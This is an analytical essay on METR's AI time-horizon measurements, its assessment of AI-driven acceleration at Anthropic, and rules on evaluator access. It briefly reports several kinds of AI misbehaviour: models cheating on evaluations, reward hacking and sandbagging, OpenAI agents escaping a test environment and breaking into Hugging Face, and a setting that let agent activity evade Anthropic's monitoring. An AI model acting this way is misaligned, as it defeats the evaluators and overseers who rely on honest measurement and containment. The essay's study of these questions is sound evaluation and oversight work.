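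In September, outside researchers published a different kind of time horizon for OpenAI's next flagship. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without letting it write out its reasoning first, and estimated a 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

The same researchers had expected this to happen much later. Based on data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and they had estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. This is evidence that one ability was growing faster than its earlier trend, at a time when METR's series had no new points. But the evidence comes from only one model, the task suite was again almost too easy for it, and work on long software projects depends heavily on written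 reasoning.

METR had known since at least the start of the year that its suite was running out of hard tasks. When it introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, METR wrote that even the new suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, and that it was prioritizing harder evaluations. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. In March, Cotra thought her METR colleagues might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure models' true horizons through the end of the year.

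The problem already affected how people read the data. Lee argued in April that, without a firm upper limit on Opus 4.6's ability, the apparent acceleration of the previous months could be a statistical artifact. He suggested that METR could add harder tasks.

January's change of suite, which roughly doubled the number of long tasks, shows how much this can help. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one. But METR had taken January's additions from an existing collection, after they passed its quality checks. For the next suite it needed much longer tasks, and it presumably had to create many of them from scratch.

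### The update of 20 November

The update, by Kinniment and colleagues, has 11 contributors. It covers public models, so METR did not need any developer's consent to publish the results. By contrast, Mother Jones noted that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on the company 15 days earlier.

METR added some tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

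If a work week means 40 hours and the reported figure is a 50% horizon, the result fits the earlier pace well. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 210 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Growth from 12 hours to 40 in that time means a doubling time of about four months. The doubling time would be a little over five months if the true figure were 30 hours, and about three months if it were 60. The result therefore supports continued fast growth but does not show acceleration.

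METR's January revision alone shortened the estimated post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131. A small change between task suites, such as from four months to 3.6, may therefore come from the tasks rather than the models.

The result also makes the higher estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 and 270 hours, unlikely. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, has a horizon of only about 40 hours, yet it solved the UK institute's Zero Energy cyber range, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The horizons were measured on different suites, so the comparison isn't proof, but METR's judgement in June that GPT-5.6 Sol was close to the best existing models now looks right. The public waited 147 days for this evidence.

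The new suite has its own weakness, which is that METR mostly estimated the human times, as it had for most of its earlier long tasks. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for skilled work in its expenditure horizon, paying three people to do one 40-hour task would cost $18,000, and 30 such tasks would cost $540,000. That is more than Rein's estimate for METR's main original tasks, and it excludes the cost of recruiting people and replacing those who fail.

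Failed human attempts can also affect the measurement. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them lengthens AI time horizons by 28 to 47%. The effect may be larger on week-long tasks if more people give up on them. A horizon of "about a work week" is therefore a rough description of what the models can do.

Fithian recommended publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a task suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to such diagnostics.

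### Tasks that need judgement

METR also gave models work that a program cannot easily score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the results. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Even so, models improved on the design task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR found none of the designs useful, so a design could evidently pass this bar without being ready for use.

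These tasks matter because AI research also requires deciding which problems are worth studying. Developers can train models intensively on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such training is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to see, as with a new research direction. A longer time horizon on checkable tasks may therefore be only weak evidence that AI can take over the rest of the research.

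Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought that a fuller understanding would require much more work. METR's Matt Putz told the magazine that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects their trends to remain difficult to establish.

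METR has only a few judgement tasks. A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year shows improvement, but it is not enough to calculate a doubling time. Adding these tasks makes METR's picture of AI research more realistic, but does not yet help measure whether progress is speeding up.

Developers have another source of evidence, the work that their own staff give to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, reports how often agents succeeded without help on research tasks inside the company:

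| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended strongly on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Fitting METR's curve to these percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling time of about five months. These horizons are much shorter than METR's, but the doubling time is not very different.

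Naam read the data much more pessimistically because he used an 80% success rate. He estimated horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's older results were 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google figure. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

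The two readings are compatible. The same fitted curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. These estimates rely on extending the curves to tasks well below two hours, where the table has no data. Researchers may also have given improving agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the progress.

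OpenAI's figures are valuable because they come from real work and the company could update them every month. But OpenAI chooses the method and decides what to publish, so the figures cannot replace METR's measurements. METR could ask for the underlying records, check a sample, and publish its own version of the table.

### How much of the delay was due to access

Press reports on the November update name GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. For both, the lag between launch and measurement was much longer than the median of 25 days for the models METR had measured after launch.

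| Model | Starting date in 2026 | Days to 20 November | Days that earlier access could have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September (first rollout) | 78 | up to 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September (release) | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June (METR's report) | 147 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April (announcement) | 218 | up to 14 |

The last column is based on METR's estimate that a measurement takes at least one to two weeks. If METR only got access to a model at its release, two weeks of earlier access would cut the lag by up to 14 days. METR already had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, so the saving is zero for these two models, though a longer window might still have helped METR deal with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. If the November update did not include GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.7, their lags are longer than the table shows, but the last column stays the same.

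At most 14 days of GPT-6 Astra's 78-day delay were therefore due to access. The task suite probably caused most of the other 64. METR could have run GPT-6 Astra on Time Horizon 1.1 in September, but it would probably have obtained only another lower bound, as it had for the weaker Mythos Preview.

METR's limited staff also played a part, and the two causes are hard to separate. A larger team would have finished the new suite sooner, and if the suite had been ready in September, the existing team could have measured GPT-6 Astra within two weeks.

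Reporting 80% horizons first could have kept the series going longer. Naam's chart puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, below the six that Todd had predicted. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best 80% horizon would not have reached eight hours until late July. METR could probably have measured the early summer models this way, although GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating would still have been a problem.

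Now that METR has harder tasks, late access could again account for most of the wait for a measurement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of the update. METR could measure it on the new tasks in one to two weeks if nothing goes wrong, and access before launch could have removed that lag. But the review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* warns users that the model reward hacks and sandbags. If it cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did, METR could again fail to get a usable number, even with early access and long enough tasks.

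## METR's assessment of acceleration inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR searched Anthropic's internal records for signs of acceleration instead of measuring another time horizon. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase now came from the company's use of AI in its own research. The report came out on 5 November, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

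Anthropic had invited METR to make this assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

### What METR received

To measure a time horizon, METR mainly needs to run a model on its tasks. To learn whether a whole company was speeding up, and why, it needed the company's own records. METR's summary, which thezvi quotes, lists what Anthropic supplied. It included:

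- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them;
- historical data on the efficiency of training and the strength of earlier models;
- figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents;
- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them;
- the amount of code that staff produced, and documents about research that AI did on its own.

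METR also interviewed about 15 key members of staff. The interviews had a wide, predefined scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics.

Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests because it considered the information too sensitive. It also redacted METR's detailed description of the data, so readers can't judge how much the gaps matter. METR called its pipeline of information "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express. METR worked most closely with two employees it believed knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring acceleration. They collected data, analysed it and gave METR feedback. Their help presumably saved METR a lot of time, but it also gave them some influence over what METR noticed.

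### How Anthropic's index works

Most of the evidence that readers can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains, the index uses item response theory, a method for putting test-takers and tests on one scale. In its simplest form, the formula resembles the one METR uses for time horizons:

p = σ(a · (C − D))

Here p is a model's predicted score on a benchmark, as a fraction of the maximum. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula.

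METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, while the index infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well different models do on it. The index can therefore include benchmarks that nobody has timed, and a model doesn't need to take all of them. But the index's points don't correspond to hours of human work, so a score on the index is not a time horizon.

Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, according to hugobowne. Few results connect Anthropic's internal tests with the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

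The measure of acceleration is again the ratio between the slopes of two fitted lines, as it was for Claude Mythos Preview. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9. (These point values are invented.)

### The estimate and its two ranges

METR found a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR reported Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

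Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the narrower interval, which describes the uncertainty in fitting lines to index scores, because it also allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of progress. Members of METR's team disagreed, but most of those who worked on the project accepted the figure of about two.

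METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was increasing its compute, but it had also been doing so before October 2025. Steady growth in compute can support steady progress, but progress speeds up only if compute starts growing faster or something else changes.

Rodriguez, an 80,000 Hours podcast host, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think these could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR stressed that this number, too, was very uncertain.

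The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. Without AI's help, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

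### What three unreleased models added

METR's assessment included Anthropic's three unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times the old pace. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included these newer models.

| Fit | Ratio to the old pace | One year's progress at the new pace |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest models | about 1.7 | about 20 months at the old pace |
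| METR, with them | about 1.9 | about 23 months at the old pace |

The card's fit may already have included some internal models, so the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the effect of these three. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is also small compared with METR's confidence interval, which contains both numbers. The new models are more useful as evidence against a single jump at Mythos Preview, because they lie along the steeper line.

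METR's report made the results public soon after Anthropic had finished training the models:

| Model | End of training in 2026 | Days until METR's report |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | July | 97 to 127 |
| Model 3 | August to September | 36 to 96 |
| Model 4 | September to October | 7 to 65 |

The lower figure for Model 4 is based on the assumption that its training had ended by the time of METR's assessment. For comparison, METR published Mythos Preview's time horizon 73 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model, and they began using it some time after its training ended.

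METR published its report a week after the assessment ended, compared with 64 days for the four-company report in the spring. The wait was presumably shorter because METR had to settle redactions with one company instead of four.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi noted in August that Anthropic had already publicly disclosed Model 2 and placed it only 1.5 points ahead on its index, which he estimated was about a month of progress. The gap was larger on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. The index may therefore have understated how useful Model 2 was for research.

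METR took much longer to identify the acceleration than to measure the individual models. It dates the change to about October 2025, roughly a year before it published the report. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because a change in the trend becomes clear only after several models.

### What Anthropic had said before

METR had already criticized Anthropic's evidence on this subject in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of the company's February risk report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating this work was very low.

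METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had used a staff survey with too small a sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. By May, METR had better reasons to agree, based on its own evaluations and the lack of reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field.

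METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. METR found something close to this in November. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

From August onwards, Anthropic and METR published several estimates of the pace:

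| Date in 2026 | Source | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | less than twice as fast |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
| by 5 November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 times on the index, about twice overall |

The August statement was less informative than it could have been. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. This is less than two, so the public statement was literally correct, but it would also have been correct if the acceleration had been 1.2. On 5 November, METR published a second report, which reviewed the public and private versions of the August risk report. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in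 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Benzinga (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic had become less confident that research was not yet twice as fast, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. Readers then waited 83 days for METR's independent estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic could have shortened this wait by publishing its own number, even without the evidence behind it.

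The difference between 1.97 and 2 mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with the increase plausibly coming from AI automating the work. Before then, the company plans to monitor its internal AI development more closely and make its AI harder to steal.

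An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show which side of this threshold Anthropic was on. Cotra, who took no part in METR's project and didn't see the unredacted text, read METR's report as evidence that the company had already crossed it. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock-market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold.

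### What METR could still disclose

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended substantially on the redacted material. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

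Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but can't examine it. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal given the stakes. The problem is serious because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same documents might have reached a different number.

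McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to withhold research methods, since a faster race would increase the risks METR worries about. But the redactions also kept METR from communicating more detailed estimates of the acceleration. His argument is weaker there, because a company could often reveal how much faster it was improving without revealing how.

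METR proposed general rules for such assessments on 14 October, while this one was still under way. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The Anthropic assessment was published promptly and disclosed that redactions existed. But the proposed rules, as Reuters describes them, would not require developers to publish the evidence, so outsiders might be unable to check a report that followed all of them.

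In November, METR told readers which of its conclusions they could not verify, which made the disclosure terms better in one respect than those of its May review. The February risk report also depended heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic, and its researchers had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this is less reassuring because Anthropic is about to sell its shares and may benefit from appearing to improve quickly. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace in the following weeks.

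### Could the doubling be smaller?

Rodriguez summarizes an alternative reading of the index by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off improvement. After allowing for this, Ord found that Anthropic was progressing only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

In the invented example above, the index rose by 19 points in the year after the break, up from 10 points a year before it. If 5 of those points came from one large training run, the remaining 14 would give a ratio of 1.4. Ord's figure lies within METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3, but below the 95% interval for its fit to the index.

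The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was only the main evidence that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR said the redacted evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously. This may be a good answer, but outsiders can't test it without seeing that evidence, so Ord's reading of the public data remains reasonable.

METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than the pace measured in those years, the ratio would drop from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly always found progress about twice as fast as before. These checks make a calculation error or a single misleading model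 less likely, but they don't rule out an unusually slow earlier period, because it would still look slow under a different method.

METR found a smaller acceleration when it compared Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of with earlier Anthropic models. It suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than theirs. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

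The time-horizon series gives another rough check. If Anthropic's index kept a steady relation to time horizons, growth 1.9 times as fast would shorten a doubling time of four months to about two. But from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, the best public horizons still doubled about every four months, which does not support the claim that the whole industry's pace has doubled. METR's two results are compatible if Anthropic was partly catching up, or if progress has sped up mostly in models that companies have not released.

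Finally, the index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so progress on it may have sped up more than progress on less clearly defined work. METR shares this concern and limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. It also points out that the index can understate acceleration, as in mathematics, where progress on tests has not sped up much even though AI has begun solving famous open problems. This suggests that the index tracks real abilities loosely, but the concern about less clearly defined work remains.

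### How much of it is due to AI?

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of 80%, so the estimate is harder to evaluate than the doubling. The timing offers it some support, because progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

Anthropic also keeps an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its research and development AI does. The share of this work in which Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight, rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Claude-led work can't explain the start of the acceleration, since there was still almost none of it four months later, in February. METR therefore thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

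The staff surveys are the weakest evidence. In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. For example, a researcher who writes code ten times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

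Outside estimates of such gains vary widely:

- METR (2026) published a survey in May in which people reported that AI made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and three times as fast. METR suspected that even these answers were too high.
- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day as before, but added that this almost certainly overstated the real gain.
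- From the same code figures, Kwa (2026) calculated that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the new code was as good as the old. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed.
- Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI yet did as much for Anthropic as having its staff work at four times their normal speed.

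Cotra's calculation shows why the size of this gain matters. If AI doubles the pace of overall progress while training compute keeps growing as before, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast if they and compute previously contributed equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

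Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so progress rises only with the square root of the researchers' work. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, which raises her rough estimate of the necessary increase in work to tenfold.

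This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are too uncertain for the match to mean much. If AI has only doubled the researchers' work, the same model implies that algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would be 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a similar speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but after METR's report he said that he had been seriously wrong. Unless the model is badly wrong, AI's help to researchers must be several times larger than people reported in METR's survey for it to explain most of a doubling in the pace of overall progress.

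In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out faster growth in training compute, because money can also pay for staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR had internal figures on several of these inputs, but readers can't see how it weighed them.

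Naam's own objection rests on the short 80% time horizons he gives for real work at OpenAI and Google. Agents that are reliable only on tasks of about 15 minutes or less seem unlikely to double the pace of research.

However, an unreliable agent can still be very useful when a person checks its work. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." If only one of the ten works, the agent has failed 90% of the time but may still have saved the researcher days. This approach works best when bad results are easy to recognize, which is less often true of strategic research decisions.

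Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expected AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic could answer part of his objection by publishing monthly figures on how often its agents complete real research tasks of different lengths. OpenAI already publishes such figures, apparently without revealing its methods to competitors.

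## Laws and proposals that would set the terms of access

Anthropic chose to let METR study its pace of research and chose how much of the evidence to make public. Several laws, pledges and proposals would take some of these decisions away from developers. But neither the EU's rules nor the American state laws require a developer to let outsiders measure its best internal model and publish the result.

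The most detailed terms compare as follows:

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | qualified independent evaluators | an independent auditor | an outside review team |
| To what | each advanced model, with exemptions | records of compliance with the law | what internal risk assessors can see |
| For how long | "adequate" time, for example 20 business days | one audit a year from 2028 | ongoing |
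| Publication | no right for evaluators in the rules on outside testing | the law sets rules for publishing audit results | findings, after limited redaction |
| Binding? | voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | yes | no |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary tool to help them comply. The drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to meet these duties, according to a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act.

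Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to have independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. They can skip this if a model is no riskier than one that has already passed, and to qualify, the model must score no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. This exemption does little harm to a series of measurements that tracks acceleration, because such a model would rarely set a new record. Companies can also proceed without outside evaluators if they searched early and found none who were qualified. This second exemption matters more because few organisations can do the work.

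The figure of 20 business days comes from an appendix to the Code on resources for internal and external evaluation teams. Signatories must give these teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods.

The Code's 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum. They cover the whole evaluation, so a developer could count time that an evaluator spent preparing before it received the model or analysing results afterwards. Under the Code, the right length also depends on how new the method is, so a developer could argue that METR's established time-horizon test needs less than 20 days.

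The Code gives a second period of 20 business days, easily confused with this one, as an example of how long a developer might keep a public call for outside evaluators open.

Some of METR's early access already came close to the Code's example. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint 20 business days before the release, but had half as long with Claude Opus 5.5. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so 20 business days of real access would usually leave time to repeat a failed run. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released 81 days after the Code came out.

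Signatories also may not store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. This clause would have helped METR when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because OpenAI did not guarantee zero data retention.

The Code is less clear about models that stay inside a company. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, and it counts a developer's own use of a model as use. But the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market, which is harder to show for a model that no customer can buy.

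The Code's appendix on outside evaluation doesn't give evaluators a right to publish. It requires them to protect confidential information, although the Code's definition of independence requires them to reach their conclusions free from the developer's control. An evaluator could therefore complete a sound measurement under the Code and the public might never see it.

### State laws in the United States

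Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, a company must hire an auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for a safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework is a public document describing how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, says that the framework must also cover risks from internal use of models. An auditor could therefore examine how a developer handles an unreleased model, but the law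 does not require the auditor to measure what that model can do.

A company's promises in its framework could make the audit more useful. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research progress that is twice as fast as before. If Anthropic includes this threshold in its Illinois framework, the auditor could check whether the company had measured its pace of research properly. A developer whose framework includes nothing about pace would probably not face such a check.

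The audits will also be late and infrequent. If METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months holds, the longest time horizon will grow roughly twelvefold between December 2026 and January 2028, and tenfold between audits.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law sets detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. METR presumably could not take on paid audits, because it accepts no money for evaluations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so an outsider who thought an auditor had seen too little could not sue.

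California and New York do not require independent audits. DLA Piper (2026) explains that their laws otherwise resemble the Illinois one, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to send the state reports on catastrophic risks and serious incidents. These reporting rules can make outside testing more visible, but they do not require it. In Illinois, for example, the transparency report must come out by the time a new model is deployed, and large developers must state in it how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a company that used none could comply by saying so.

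Large developers must also send Illinois summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California imposes the same requirement. These summaries come much more often than the audits and cover the models that outsiders know least about, but the developers write them, and they go to state agencies.

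### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Auditing internal controls is also a different task from measuring a model's abilities. The accord might help evaluators gain access to models, but it is a weak basis for a series of time-horizon measurements.

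Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more specific promise, committing the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Under the terms reported in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators would have desks, company laptops and ongoing access, with permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. Anthropic could redact information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or important for security, but it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

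These terms would be better than those METR had in 2025, when OpenAI had to approve METR's text. But the exception for commercially sensitive information is wide. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity to defend its redactions from METR's November report on the company's pace of research, so embedded evaluators could have their findings redacted for the same reason.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. These are all public statements that a company can withdraw.

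Evaluators had already tried the approach twice. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from another program, so that Anthropic's monitoring missed it. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been unlikely to notice this.

The other case followed an incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, studying what the agents had done. Even on site, they could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

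Since the promises, Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in public. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic had granted METR employee-level access. But METR's assessment of the company's pace started a month before Amodei's promise and ended in October, so it was not yet the permanent arrangement he described. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe only one embedded assessment for OpenAI, the Hugging Face investigation, which came before Altman's pledge.

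### What researchers propose

The January 2026 paper by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tries to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary for access before release. It separates three things that an agreement can vary: how deeply evaluators can examine the model, how much they learn about it, and how much time they get. It combines the first two into three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
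|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | black-box: send inputs and read outputs | minimal | minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | grey-box: also see some internal values and train the model further on the evaluator's data | substantial | a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | white-box: full access to internal states and training signals | comprehensive | a step-change in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the result |

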